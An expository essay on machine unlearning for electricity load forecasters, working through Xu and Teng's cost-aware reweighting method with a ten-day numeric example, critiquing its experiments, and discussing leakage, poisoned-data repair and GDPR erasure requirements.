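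An accurate forecast of the whole probability distribution would avoid much of the conflict, because the operator could use it to find the best schedule for any set of costs. On the test days, a forecaster that returns only 110 MW gives the best schedule as long as shortages cost more than surpluses. If surpluses cost more, the best schedule would drop to 90 MW, and the operator would have to retrain the forecaster. The distribution forecast would still be valid, but a distribution is harder to estimate than a single number, especially for many regions at once.

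## Unlearning guided by decision cost in electricity load forecasting

Xu and Teng's task-aware unlearning (TAMU) uses the same deletion step and weight-selection program as performance-aware unlearning (PAMU), but it chooses the weights of the remaining samples to limit the cost of running the grid instead of the forecast error. The hard part is calculating how that cost changes with the forecaster's parameters, because the cost depends on two optimization problems that the operator solves in sequence.

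### From a forecast to a cost

TAMU has seven steps:

1. Forecast the load at each bus for every hour in the test set. A bus is a point in the network where lines, generators and customers connect.
2. Dispatch: schedule the generators as cheaply as possible for the forecast load.
3. Redispatch: correct for any shortage or surplus as cheaply as possible, given the actual load.
4. Add up the costs of both stages and average them over the test set.
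5. Calculate the slope of this average cost with respect to each parameter of the forecaster.
6. Use the slope to estimate how each remaining sample affects the cost, and choose new weights within the two caps.
7. Update the parameters with one Newton step on the reweighted remaining set.

Write $p$ for the generator outputs and $r_j$ for the forecast load at bus $j$ that the operator plans to leave unserved. Dispatch solves

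$$\text{minimize } p^{\top}Qp + c^{\top}p + k\sum_j r_j$$

The first two terms are the cost of generation. The constraints keep every generator and line within its limits and balance supply with forecast load at every bus. The penalty $k$ is large, so $r$ stays at zero unless the grid can't meet all of the forecast load.

Redispatch takes the scheduled outputs as fixed and compares them with the actual load. The operator can cut off load $u_j$ or put surplus generation $v_j$ into storage:

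$$\text{minimize } a_2\lVert u\rVert^2 + a_1\sum_j u_j + b_2\lVert v\rVert^2 + b_1\sum_j v_j$$

Xu and Teng set $a_1 > b_1$ and $a_2 > b_2$, which makes cutting customers off more expensive than storing a surplus. The total cost $G$, which they call the generator cost, is the generation cost from dispatch plus this penalty for forecast errors.

The redispatch model lets generators reduce their scheduled output but not increase it, so every shortage means cutting off customers. A real operator would normally call on reserve generators first, so the model probably exaggerates the harm of forecasting too low. Unlike MSE, it does account for location. If a line is full, a surplus at one bus can't relieve a shortage at another, so the same error costs more in some places than in others.

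### The slope of the cost

The cost depends on the generator outputs, the outputs depend on the forecast, and the forecast depends on the parameters. The chain rule multiplies the slopes along the way:

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial \theta} = \left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial p} + \frac{\partial G}{\partial (u,v)}\,\frac{\partial (u,v)}{\partial p}\right)\frac{\partial p}{\partial \hat{y}}\,\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial \theta}$$

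The bracket has two terms because an extra scheduled megawatt affects the cost in two ways. It has to be generated, and it changes how much load the operator later sheds or stores.

The ten-day example has one bus, generation costs nothing, and the operator schedules exactly the forecast, so raising the forecast by 1 MW raises the schedule by 1 MW. On a 110 MW day, this avoids 1 MW of shortage and saves 10. On a 90 MW day, it adds 1 MW of surplus and costs 1. With equal numbers of both days, the average slope is (−10 + 1)/2 = −4.5. If generation cost 2 per MW, the slope would be −2.5, and the operator would gain less from forecasting high.

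The slopes $\partial (u,v)/\partial p$ and $\partial p/\partial\hat{y}$ are harder to get on a real network, because each describes how the solution of an optimization problem changes with its inputs. Xu and Teng prove that these slopes exist under two conditions:

- The quadratic costs are strictly positive. If two generators had the same constant price, any split of the load between them would be equally cheap, and there would be no single answer to how each output responds to the forecast.
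- The constraints that bind at the solution are linearly independent, so none of them merely repeats a combination of the others.

The dispatch problem as written does not quite meet the first condition, since unserved load has only a linear cost and the voltage angles that determine line flows have none. This is probably harmless, because the power balance fixes the angles once the outputs are known, and unserved load normally stays at zero.

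The proof shows that the solution is an affine function of the forecast, meaning a constant plus a fixed multiple of each load. The slopes stay fixed only while the same constraints bind, though Xu and Teng conclude that they don't depend on the forecast. Suppose two otherwise identical generators share the load, and one can produce at most 50 MW. Each supplies half of any extra megawatt until the forecast reaches 100 MW, after which the generator without that limit supplies all of it. At exactly 100 MW, the slope depends on whether the forecast rises or falls, and neither condition rules this out.

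Such points are rare enough that the software will usually find a usable slope. The larger risk is that reweighting moves the forecasts past one of them, and then the estimated effects on cost no longer apply. *Blending Data and Model for Robust and Secure Power System Operation* (Xu, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the unlearning study, describes a related problem in training a forecaster directly on cost for a similar grid. The cost could rise sharply when constraints started or stopped binding, so Xu had to cap the size of the gradient to keep training stable.

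### The ten-day example with cost as the guide

With a cost slope of −4.5 and a Hessian of 16, each remaining 90 MW day has an estimated effect of 4.5 × 20/16 = 5.625 per unit of weight, and each 110 MW day has an estimated effect of −5.625. In PAMU, the estimated effects were zero on these test days because the MSE was already at its minimum, where its slope is zero. The cost is not at its minimum at 100 MW, so TAMU can reweight the remaining days to reduce it.

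| $\lambda_1$ | Change to the remaining days | Forecast (MW) | Cost | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (complete deletion) | 97.5 | 66.25 | 106.25 |
| 0.25 | Double two high days | 100 | 55 | 100 |
| 0.5 | Double three high days, drop one low day | 102 | 46 | 104 |
| 1 | Double three high days, drop five low days | 110 | 10 | 200 |

At $\lambda_1 = 0.25$ the forecaster returns to the cost and MSE it had before the deletion. Up to this point, cost and MSE rank the forecasters the same way. At $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ the forecaster costs the operator less than the original but is less accurate. At $\lambda_1 = 1$ the program has removed every low day and reached the forecast that is best under the 10-to-1 penalties, with twice the original MSE.

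As with PAMU, several solutions tie at $\lambda_1 = 0.5$. The others forecast between 102.5 and 105 MW and cost between 43.75 and 32.5, although the program predicts 43.75 for all of them. The overshoot saves money here, but it would have raised the cost if the operator had started near the cheapest forecast.

### The load-forecasting experiment

Xu and Teng used hourly loads and weather for 2019 from a synthetic model of the Texas grid, and solved the dispatch problems on a modified version of the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard small test network. Each sample is one hour, with a load at each of the 14 buses. For each load, the forecaster takes six weather measurements and four numbers that encode the weekday and the hour. Past demand is not an input, so deleting an hour doesn't raise the problem of overlapping windows.

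They tested three forecasters. The linear one uses the same ten coefficients for all 14 loads. The other two are neural networks. The convolutional network (CNN) passes small filters over the inputs, and the MLP-Mixer alternates between combining inputs within each load and combining them across loads. They trained each network's earlier layers on the first 30% of the training data, froze them, and fitted the last layer on the rest. This last layer has 896 weights and turns 64 features into 14 forecasts.

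They first deleted between 5% and 30% of the training data without reweighting. For the linear forecaster, all three scores on the test set got worse as the deleted share grew. Cost changed the most relative to the original model, rising by about 20% when 20% of the data was deleted. Scores on the remaining set improved, as expected when a model no longer has to fit the deleted hours.

The 20% is a share of total cost, most of which may be generation that even a perfect forecast would require. If half the original cost were unavoidable, a 20% rise in the total would be a 40% rise in the cost of forecast errors. (The ten-day example also shows a 20% rise after a 20% deletion, but that is a coincidence.)

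They then asked whether the same hours matter for all three criteria. For 1,000 remaining hours, half with a total forecast below the actual load and half above, they estimated each hour's influence on the test MSE, MAPE and cost. These are the correlations between those influences in the linear model:

| Pair of criteria | Correlation |
|---|---|
| MSE and MAPE | 0.829 |
| MSE and cost | 0.073 |
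| MAPE and cost | −0.480 |

An hour that helps MSE usually helps MAPE, but its effect on MSE is almost unrelated to its effect on cost. The negative correlation between influence on MAPE and influence on cost may arise because MAPE favours low forecasts, while expensive shortages favour high ones. In the ten-day example, raising the forecast from 100 MW makes MAPE slightly worse but lowers the cost, so each day's influence on MAPE has the opposite sign to its influence on cost. The correlation is exactly −1 because there is only one parameter. With ten coefficients, the forecasts can change in other ways, so the conflict is only partial.

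The last test deleted 25% of the data and varied $\lambda_1$ up to 0.25. As the budget grew, each version recovered and then beat the original model's score on the criterion it protected. For the linear forecaster, protecting MSE also helped MAPE somewhat, and vice versa, but protecting cost made both worse.

Xu and Teng's plots suggest that protecting a statistical criterion could raise costs. TAMU's costs for the linear forecaster range from roughly 800 to 1,150, including the cost after complete deletion. Adding PAMU's costs to the plot extends the range to about 1,600. At least one version of PAMU therefore seems to have cost much more than deletion alone, while improving the score it was designed to protect. This is the study's strongest result for an operator choosing between the two methods.

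The budget is also large in absolute terms. A year has 8,760 hours, and 80% of them, or 7,008, were used for training. Deleting a quarter of those leaves 5,256. With $\lambda_1 = 0.25$, the program can drop or double 1,314 of the remaining hours, which is three-quarters of the number deleted.

### Why the networks behaved differently

In the two networks, protecting any one criterion improved all three, though it helped most with the criterion it targeted. Xu and Teng's explanation is that the networks are more accurate than the linear model, which leaves less room for accuracy and cost to disagree. This fits the general argument that nearly perfect forecasts lead to nearly perfect decisions. Their plots only partly support it, however. These are the approximate ranges covered by the reweighting plots, with MSE in the plots' own units:

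| Forecaster | MSE | MAPE (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3.5–5.0 | 12–16 | 800–1,600 |
| CNN | 3.5–5.5 | 9–10 | 480–560 |
| MLP-Mixer | 4.5–6.5 | 9.5–11 | 540–620 |

The networks are clearly better than the linear model on MAPE and cost, but not on MSE, where the MLP-Mixer looks worse. Whether they are "more accurate" therefore depends on the choice between MAPE and MSE, which is the choice the study warns about.

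Xu and Teng gave a more direct reason in the first version of the paper, submitted in August 2023 and revised in March 2024. In the network they tested, the influences on cost and on the statistical criteria were more closely correlated than in the linear model, though less closely than the influences on MSE and MAPE were with each other. They concluded that weights chosen for any one criterion would therefore help the others. The final version omits this explanation and reports correlations only for the linear forecaster. The two explanations are compatible, since greater accuracy could make the influences correlate more closely.

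The forecaster's flexibility probably matters as well. The linear forecaster shares ten coefficients across 14 loads, so it can avoid shortages mainly by raising many forecasts together, including those that were already too high. A last layer with 896 weights can raise the forecast at one bus without changing the others.

The table also shows that every network run in the plots cost less than every linear run, including the linear runs that TAMU optimized for cost. Although the paper doesn't point it out, an operator using the linear model would save more by switching to the CNN than by any choice of weights.

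### The sign of an influence

Xu and Teng's formula for $e_i$, the influence that PAMU uses to select weights, has the opposite sign from their description of it. They write that a positive value means the criterion gets worse after unlearning the sample. But raising the weight of sample $i$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ moves the parameters by about $-\epsilon H_R^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$, which changes the test criterion by $\epsilon e_i$. A positive value therefore means that adding weight makes the criterion worse, so removing the sample makes it better.

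The ten-day example confirms this. A 110 MW day has a cost influence of −5.625. After two such days have been deleted, deleting a third 110 MW day lowers the forecast from 97.5 to 95.7 MW and raises the cost from 66.25 to 74.29. By the paper's description, the negative influence should have meant that deleting the day lowered the cost.

The mistake also affects one of their interpretations. Most of the negative cost influences in their plots belong to hours when the forecast was too low, and they say that unlearning such hours tends to reduce the cost. In fact, giving those hours more weight reduces the cost, because it raises the forecasts. This makes more sense, since shortages are the more expensive error.

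The results still hold, because the program that selects the weights uses the formula correctly and reversing every sign leaves a correlation unchanged. But someone who used the description to decide which records were safe to delete would get the answer backwards.

### How far the results can be trusted

Xu's thesis does not remove the doubt about choosing and scoring the weights on the same test set, because it repeats the study with the same split (the first 80% of the data for training and the rest for testing) and mentions no separate validation set. In the linear case there is little room to fit noise, since the weights depend on the test set only through a slope with ten entries and the choice of $\lambda_1$, but for the networks the slope has 896 entries.

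The season is a bigger concern. If the data are in date order, as "first 80%" suggests, training ends around October 19 and the test set covers the rest of the year. The program can then improve the test score by favouring hours that resemble late autumn, even if no data have been deleted. An operator in mid-October wouldn't have the actual loads for the next ten weeks.

Neither the paper nor the thesis explains how Xu and Teng chose the hours to delete, so it is also unclear what the 20% rise in cost represents. Deleting a random fifth of 7,008 hours should barely change ten coefficients. Such a large rise almost certainly means the deleted hours differed from the rest, perhaps because they came from one part of the year. The result shows that a deletion can be expensive, but it can't be used to estimate the cost of a typical request.

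The experiment also does not match the privacy problem that motivates it. Each sample covers the whole system for one hour, but a customer would ask an operator to forget only their own records, which form a small part of the load at one bus in every hour. Removing them means subtracting that customer's use from the training targets and keeping all the hours.

Suppose a factory used 2 MW on each of the ten days. Without its readings, the daily loads become 88 and 108 MW, and the forecast falls to 98 MW. The same Newton update, applied to the corrected targets, gives exactly this forecast. But if the factory is still connected, the operator still has to supply it, and the average cost rises from 55 to 64. It would make more sense to forecast the factory's load in some other way than to reweight the other customers' data. The experiment is closer to the case of bad records, where an operator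 might well discard whole hours after a fault or an attack, but Xu and Teng didn't test that case with corrupted data.

They measure completeness only by the distance from the retrained model's parameters, and report no membership test. Complete deletion in the linear model doesn't need one, because the parameters are identical to the retrained model's. For reweighted models, a test might reveal little either way. In Ye's study of stock-market volatility forecasters, models trained with and without a quiet year often behaved much alike, because they had memorized little from it. When Ye compared losses on individual deleted windows, the original model had the lower loss at most 69% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. A load forecaster with ten coefficients has even less capacity to memorize an hour of data.

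The evaluation also lacks a comparison with the simpler method of deleting the data completely and then adding a fixed margin to every forecast. In the ten-day example, deleting the two days and adding 2.5 MW returns the cost to 55 without changing the retrained parameters. Adding 12.5 MW instead lowers the cost to 10, the same as TAMU at its largest budget. On a network with line limits, a single margin for all buses would save less. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much of TAMU's saving required reweighting.

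The size of the saving also depends on the penalties and on how heavily loaded the grid is. In the thesis chapter on cost-trained forecasters, which uses the same data source and test network, Xu scaled the loads up until the grid could only just serve them. If the unlearning study did the same, forecast errors would cost more than on a grid with spare capacity.

Xu lists two further limits of this general approach. It requires convex problems, which excludes decisions such as whether to switch a generator on. It is also slow, because it solves the dispatch problems exactly at every training step, and this restricts its use on large grids. The slowness is less of a problem for TAMU than for training, because TAMU calculates the slope only once per deletion. With 1,752 test hours, that means solving 3,504 small problems.

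### Later work

Xu and Teng published their code, and the thesis describes its experimental results as "partially reproducible". No independent replication of TAMU seems to have appeared. *Privacy Preservation through Practical Machine Unlearning* (2025) summarizes the two methods and concludes from them that data poisoning is a strong reason for unlearning besides privacy, but it does not test either method.

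Ye provides the most relevant later evidence, although the study concerns market volatility and does not test TAMU or score decisions. Ye trained 3,200 pairs of models, one with a chosen set of data and one without, and compared their forecasts for later years. Deleting 2020, the year of the COVID crash, improved all three useful network designs in all four test years. Deleting a recent quiet year generally made forecasts worse. A simple four-parameter benchmark lost a little skill without 2020, so the same records can harm one model and help another.

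These results contradict Xu and Teng's claim that unlearning "inevitably" degrades performance, at least as a general rule. They also support the suspicion about the deleted hours. When Ye removed the same number of windows at random, the models showed almost no sign of having memorized them, so the choice of windows mattered much more than the number.

Ye also tried four approximate methods on the three useful designs. Only one of the twelve combinations stayed close to the retrained model in every test, because a threshold fixed in advance happened to be set at a suitable value. A method made specifically for forecasters, which pushes predictions for the deleted period toward random noise, did badly. At its most aggressive settings, it cut one model's rank correlation on new data from 0.49 to 0.42. Noise was the wrong target because a model retrained without 2020 still predicted that year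 with a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.55 for the original.

Shi and colleagues instead try to match the retrained model's forecasts. They estimate what a retrained network would predict for each deleted window, using a less computationally demanding approximation fitted to the remaining data, and correct the estimates with a small generative model trained on the differences between such approximations and real networks. They then train the original model toward the corrected estimates. They report that this comes closer to retraining than the other efficient methods they tried, while keeping forecasts for the remaining data accurate. Like Ye, they evaluate forecasts but not the decisions that depend on them, so the evidence for Xu and Teng's finding that, after a deletion, accuracy or cost can improve while the other worsens still comes from one simulated grid.

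## Whether a reweighted model has forgotten less, and how much forgetting to require

Xu and Teng call unlearning complete when it produces the same model as retraining on the remaining data. Reweighting usually moves the forecaster away from the retrained model, so by their definition it makes the deletion less complete. The definition depends on how far apart the two models are, but not on whether the deleted data contributed to the difference.

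*Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) instead requires the model after deletion to be statistically almost indistinguishable from something that does not depend on the deleted record, whether or not the model resembles a retrained one. A forecaster that returned 80 MW every day, whatever its training data, would be useless but would reveal nothing about any customer. It would pass this test but fail Xu and Teng's. Completeness can therefore mean either closeness to the retrained model or independence from the deleted data.

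A model can be independent of the deleted data and still predict them well, as the retrained image classifiers did. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found the same for a language model, and *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that near-duplicates in the remaining data can cause this. So if a reweighted forecaster behaves like the original, that alone does not show that the deleted data still influence it.

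### The same forecast from different sources

After the operator deletes two of the 110 MW days, five 90 MW days and three 110 MW days remain. Giving each remaining high day a weight of 5/3 produces the original forecast again:

$$\frac{5 \times 90 + 3 \times \tfrac{5}{3} \times 110}{5 + 3 \times \tfrac{5}{3}} = 100$$

This forecaster is 2.5 MW from complete deletion by the closeness standard, the same distance as if the operator had deleted nothing. Whether it is independent of the deleted days depends on how the operator arrived at 5/3.

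If the operator chooses the weight that restores the original forecast, that weight depends on the deleted readings. If demand on the two deleted days had averaged 130 MW instead of 110 MW, the original forecast would have been 104 MW, and restoring it would have taken a weight of 3.89. The remaining days are the same in both cases, so the difference in weight comes entirely from the deleted readings. Anyone who knows the readings for the eight remaining days, which add up to 780 MW, can recover the average of the deleted ones from the new forecast: (10 × 100 − 780) / 2 = 110 MW.

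Now suppose the operator retrains first, which gives 97.5 MW, and then picks the weight with the lowest MSE on separate validation days, half at 90 MW and half at 110 MW. The best forecast for those days is 100 MW, so the weight is again 5/3. The forecast is the same as the original, but it does not depend on the deleted readings, because the weight would be 5/3 whatever they had been.

The group weights of De Min and colleagues, which are also 5/3 here, fall in between. They depend only on how many days of each kind the operator deleted, so they reveal that both deleted days were high but not what the readings were.

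PAMU estimates each sample's effect at the original parameters, so its weights can depend on the deleted data. With test days of 92 and 112 MW and $\lambda_1 = 0.25$, it returned the forecast to 100 MW. If the two deleted days had been 130 MW, the original forecast of 104 MW would have been above the ideal of 102 MW, so the program would have doubled two of the low days and produced a final forecast of 96 MW. The remaining days and test days are the same in both cases, so someone could infer something about the deleted readings from the final forecast. The 96 MW forecast is also less accurate than deletion without reweighting, with an MSE of 136 instead of 120.25. If the operator calculates the effects from the retrained model, the result is 100 MW in both cases.

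An operator could still break the independence by raising $\lambda_1$ until the forecaster regains its old test score. This uses the original model as a target, even if the operator calculates the weights from the retrained one. PUMA has this problem by design, since Wu and colleagues set out to preserve the original model's performance. To keep the independence, the validation data must also exclude the records of the customer who asked for deletion.

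For a linear forecaster, calculating the effects from the retrained model means solving only one more system of equations. TAMU also needs the slope of the cost at the new parameters, so the operator has to recalculate it for each request instead of reusing the slope from the original model. For a network without frozen layers, the operator has to retrain from scratch to get a clean starting point, which unlearning was supposed to avoid. The operator also has to hold back validation data that it could otherwise use for training or testing.

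How a model was produced therefore matters as well as distance, and nobody can establish this by inspecting the parameters. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that different datasets can produce the same trained model but require very different models after the same deletion. For example, a forecast of 100 MW could be the average of ten days of data or of fifty. Deleting two 110 MW days should lower it to 97.5 MW in the first case and to 99.58 MW in the second. An auditor given a model that forecasts 100 MW cannot tell whether the operator reweighted it using validation data or never deleted anything, so the operator would have to document how it chose the weights.

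### Leakage through choices about other data

There seems to be no published attack on the weights in PAMU or TAMU. The closest evidence comes from *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026), which studied a method that some developers hope will protect privacy. The developer uses a small private dataset only to choose useful samples from a large public pool, then trains a model on those samples. The model never trains on the private data, but Wahdany and colleagues could still infer which private records had guided the choice.

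The attacks targeted three stages: the score given to each public sample, the list of chosen samples, and the final model. One scoring method, which resembles PAMU, uses gradients to estimate how much a public sample would help with each private record, then averages over the private records. An attacker who has the scores and a list of candidate records can use least squares to find the combination of records that best explains the scores. Averaging gave more protection than a method based on the single most similar record, but small private datasets remained highly vulnerable.

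In PAMU, the test or validation set corresponds to the private dataset, because its average gradient determines the weights. Calculating the weights from a retrained model and separate validation data therefore protects the deleted customers but could expose the customers in the validation set. Public regional load totals would be safer validation data. Wahdany and colleagues also found that a differentially private version of the selection step, which adds noise, reduced the leakage, but they leave the loss of performance for later work.

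The practical danger for a load forecaster is probably small. An operator has no reason to publish its weights, and the attack on the final model worked only after the researchers had inserted specially made samples into the public pool. An outsider would struggle to insert days into a grid operator's records. But the results refute the argument that a model must be private because it never trained on the data.

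### Leakage from exact retraining

Even exact retraining can fail the independence test if people decide whether to request deletion after seeing what the model does. In a small example from Chourasia and Shah, records can take only the values −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the "model" is the sum of the records. One database contains −2, −1 and 2, so the operator publishes −1. Another contains −2, 1 and 2, so the operator publishes 1. Suppose everyone with a negative value requests deletion if the published sum is negative, and everyone with a positive value requests it otherwise. After exact retraining, the sum is 2 in the first case and −2 in the second. The middle record is gone from both databases, but an observer can tell from the new sum whether it was −1 or 1.

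*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that this gap in the proofs can lead to actual failures. Some methods with perfect guarantees for requests fixed in advance produced models clearly different from retrained ones when the requests depended on earlier models. Differential privacy restores the guarantee because it limits how much the published model can reveal about anyone, and so how much later requests can depend on one person's data. In the experiments, adding less noise than the theorems require was enough to defeat the request strategies tested.

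Comparing the models before and after a deletion is a more direct attack. Suppose an outsider kept a copy of the original forecaster and knows that the operator cut the training days from ten to eight. The readings for the two deleted days must add up to 10 × 100 − 8 × 97.5 = 220 MW. If the operator had deleted only one day, the same calculation would give that day's reading exactly. The calculation would fail against a forecaster reweighted to 100 MW using validation data, even though that forecaster is further from the retrained model.

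*A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes how attackers can use such differences to work out whose data was in the training set. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (2025) presents an attack that recovers deleted text from language models even after exact retraining. The attack uses the original model to steer the retrained one toward the deleted text, and in some cases it doubled the rate of successful extraction.

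Chourasia and Shah exclude these comparisons from their definition because the comparisons rely on a model published before the request. This limit is reasonable because an operator cannot recall every copy of an old model. But under this definition, a deletion request can still expose a record that would have been harder to find without the request. Processing requests in batches helps because the comparison then reveals only their combined effect.

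A drawback of batching is that the customer's data stay in the model until the next batch. Most unlearning methods also need the deleted records, so the operator has to keep them until then. In *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, Newatia, Cooper and colleagues (2026) avoid this by saving the total gradient at the end of training. The operator can then erase the records at once and later find the forget set's gradient by subtracting the remaining set's gradient from the saved total. But the saved gradient still depends on the deleted records, and Chourasia and Shah's definition rules out keeping such hidden information. Newatia and colleagues argue that recovering individual records from it would be difficult in practice.

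### A minimum amount of forgetting, or a price for it

An operator that accepts some conflict between forgetting and performance can handle it in two ways. Let $C(\theta)$ be the performance loss and $D(\theta)$ the shortfall from complete deletion. The operator can set a limit $\tau$ on the shortfall and find the best model within it, or set a price $\mu$ and add the two together:

$$\text{minimize } C(\theta) \ \text{ subject to } \ D(\theta) \le \tau \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{minimize } C(\theta) + \mu\,D(\theta)$$

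For privacy requests, the case for a limit is that the amount of forgetting should not depend on how useful the data are to someone else. Suppose that shortages cost 10 per megawatt and surpluses cost 1, and that $D$ is the distance from the retrained forecast of 97.5 MW. Between 90 and 110 MW, each extra megawatt in the forecast lowers the average cost by 4.5. If the operator adds a penalty of 4 per megawatt of $D$, the saving exceeds the penalty and the best forecast is 110 MW. If shortages cost 5, each extra megawatt saves 2, which is less than the penalty, and the best forecast is 97.5 MW. The customer would get either complete deletion or almost none, depending on the price of emergency power. Limiting $D$ to 1 MW gives a forecast of 98.5 MW in both cases.

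The choice can also change which unlearning method looks best. Lizzo and Heck applied their forgetting threshold, a p-value above 0.1, to several methods on Llama 3. An existing method called FLAT scored 0.610 on utility, down from 0.623 before unlearning, and their own method scored 0.605. But FLAT failed the threshold with a p-value of 0.084, while theirs passed with 0.257. Someone who ranked the methods by utility alone, or gave forgetting little weight, would have chosen FLAT. A weakness of limits is that a small change in a somewhat arbitrary threshold can change which methods pass, as FLAT's narrow miss shows.

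On the opposing side, Xu and Teng argue that complete deletion harms the customers who stay by making the forecaster worse. Wu and colleagues add that removing a record discards patterns it shares with other records as well as what is unique to it, and that repeated deletions can leave too little data to train a good model. These drawbacks are real. A household that asks for deletion has a claim over its own readings, but hardly over the general fact that demand rises on cold evenings.

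The harm could also be larger than tests with random deletions suggest. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, point out that people may respond to earlier changes in the model or coordinate their requests, as when a guild of authors votes to withdraw all its members' books. They prove that both abilities can increase the damage. In their image-classification experiments, deletions chosen using the Shapley value, a measure of each sample's contribution to performance, did clearly more harm than random ones. They studied requesters who want to do as much damage as possible, so their results describe a bad case rather than a typical one.

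In the ten-day example, if all five high days disappear, the forecast falls to 90 MW and the average cost rises from 55 to 100. Reweighting cannot help, because every weighted average of five 90 MW days is 90 MW. The remaining customers would need new data or a safety margin added to the forecast. So their interests are a good reason for the operator to spend money on performance, but a weaker reason to keep some of the departed customers' influence.

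Remaining customers have a privacy interest too. Cianfarani and Cohen cite earlier work in which removing the samples most vulnerable to membership attacks made other samples more vulnerable. Chourasia and Shah show that, when requests can depend on published models, protecting the deleted records requires protecting the remaining ones.

For privacy requests, it is better to fix the requirement first and then improve performance within it, as Chourasia and Shah do. The requirement should be independence from the deleted data, since requiring closeness rules out improvements that have nothing to do with the deleted customer. With suitable validation data, the operator in the example could raise the forecast from 97.5 MW to 110 MW without using the deleted days, which would lower the cost from 66.25 to 10. Part of the dilemma that Xu and Teng describe comes from measuring completeness as distance.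 The rest would remain under any measure, because no choice of weights can replace information that only the deleted records contained.

### Faulty data

When the data are wrong, the operator wants a forecaster without the fault, and the retrained model may still have it. Suppose that demand was really 90 MW on all ten days and a broken meter produced all five readings of 110 MW. If the operator finds and removes only two of the five, retraining gives 97.5 MW, which corrects only a quarter of the original 10 MW error. An unlearning method that matched the retrained model perfectly would have the same 7.5 MW error.

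Reweighting can do better here if the operator has a few days of readings it trusts. Once the operator has deleted the first two high days, the remaining three have the most harmful estimated effects, measured against validation days of 90 MW. With $\lambda_1 = 0.375$, the program drops all three without anyone having to identify them as faulty, and the forecast is exactly 90 MW. But if the validation readings came from the same broken meter, the program would preserve the fault. It could also drop accurate readings from unusual days that the validation set does not contain.

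Goel and colleagues score this kind of unlearning by accuracy on the inputs that the bad data affected and accuracy on everything else. They also vary the share of bad samples that the developer has found. Matching a retrained model is meant to save computation, whereas removing a fault when only some of the bad data has been identified requires inferring what the rest looks like. The bad samples don't need to be kept private, however, so an operator can freely use the original model when choosing weights.

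In the tests on images, one method, selective synaptic dampening, managed this inference in one case. An attacker had added a small white patch to some training images and labelled them all as the same class, so that the model would misclassify any image with the patch. Dampening removed this effect with only 10% of the altered images identified, while retraining failed even with 80%. However, dampening also reduced accuracy on ordinary images, and it failed completely when labels had been swapped between two similar classes, such as cats and dogs.

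Later methods have reduced these drawbacks. *Potion* (2024) removed poisoned data with an average accuracy loss of 1.41%, down from 5.68%. Newatia and colleagues also report success with only 10% of the corrupted data identified. *Delta-Influence* (2024) instead looks for the rest of the bad data first. Starting from as few as one test example that the model gets wrong because of the attack, it uses influence functions to trace the training samples responsible. Retraining without those samples removed several kinds of attack. Retraining is a sound goal again once the operator has found enough of the bad data.

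Finding all the poisoned data does not guarantee that an approximate method will work. *MUBox* (2025) assumes that the developer has identified every poisoned sample and still finds that success varies greatly with the type and setting of the attack. When the number of images with wrong labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method could no longer maintain its accuracy on the test set.

These tests all use image classifiers and mostly deliberate attacks, so they are weak evidence of how often each method would succeed on meter readings. They do support judging a repair by the model's performance on trusted data from the affected conditions. When the data is faulty, forgetting can reasonably be weighed against model performance, because no customer loses a right if the operator keeps the useful part of a bad record.

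### What the law requires

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right to have their personal data erased without undue delay on certain grounds, such as when an organisation has processed the data unlawfully. An operator that receives a valid request must therefore erase the stored readings. Whether it must also change a trained forecaster depends on whether the forecaster contains personal data.

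The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) works to keep national regulators consistent in applying this law. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the board concluded that training on personal data does not always make a model personal data, but that nobody can assume such a model is anonymous either. Regulators should decide case by case. To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions for every person in its training data:

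1. The likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model is "insignificant".
2. The likelihood of obtaining the data through queries, deliberately or by accident, is also insignificant.

The assessment covers all means that the operator or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model open to the public may need more testing than one that only employees can reach. The operator has to document its case. The EDPB warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. If using the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that use.

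This test resembles independence more than closeness, because it concerns what someone could learn about a person. A reweighted forecaster could pass even if its parameters differed from a retrained model's, and an exactly retrained model could still fail. A forecaster with ten coefficients, fitted to the combined load of thousands of customers, would probably count as anonymous, but one fitted to the load of a single house might not.

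If a regulator finds that a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, it can fine the developer, restrict processing, or order the developer to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, it can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if that is proportionate. The EDPB lists factors to consider, including the risk to individuals, the seriousness of the violation, the amount of data, and technical and financial feasibility. It also says regulators may consider remedies such as retraining.

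The EDPB sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant" and no tolerance like ε, and it does not require testing with a particular attack. It mentions unlearning mainly as an example of an extra safeguard, without saying when an approximate method is good enough. It also does not say whether a loss of forecast accuracy for other customers could justify leaving some influence in place, though an operator might try to argue this on grounds of proportionality.

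It is also unclear whether the right to erasure covers attacks that compare the old and new models. Chourasia and Shah believe it does not. But the EDPB tells regulators to consider additional information an attacker may have, which could include a saved copy of the original forecaster.
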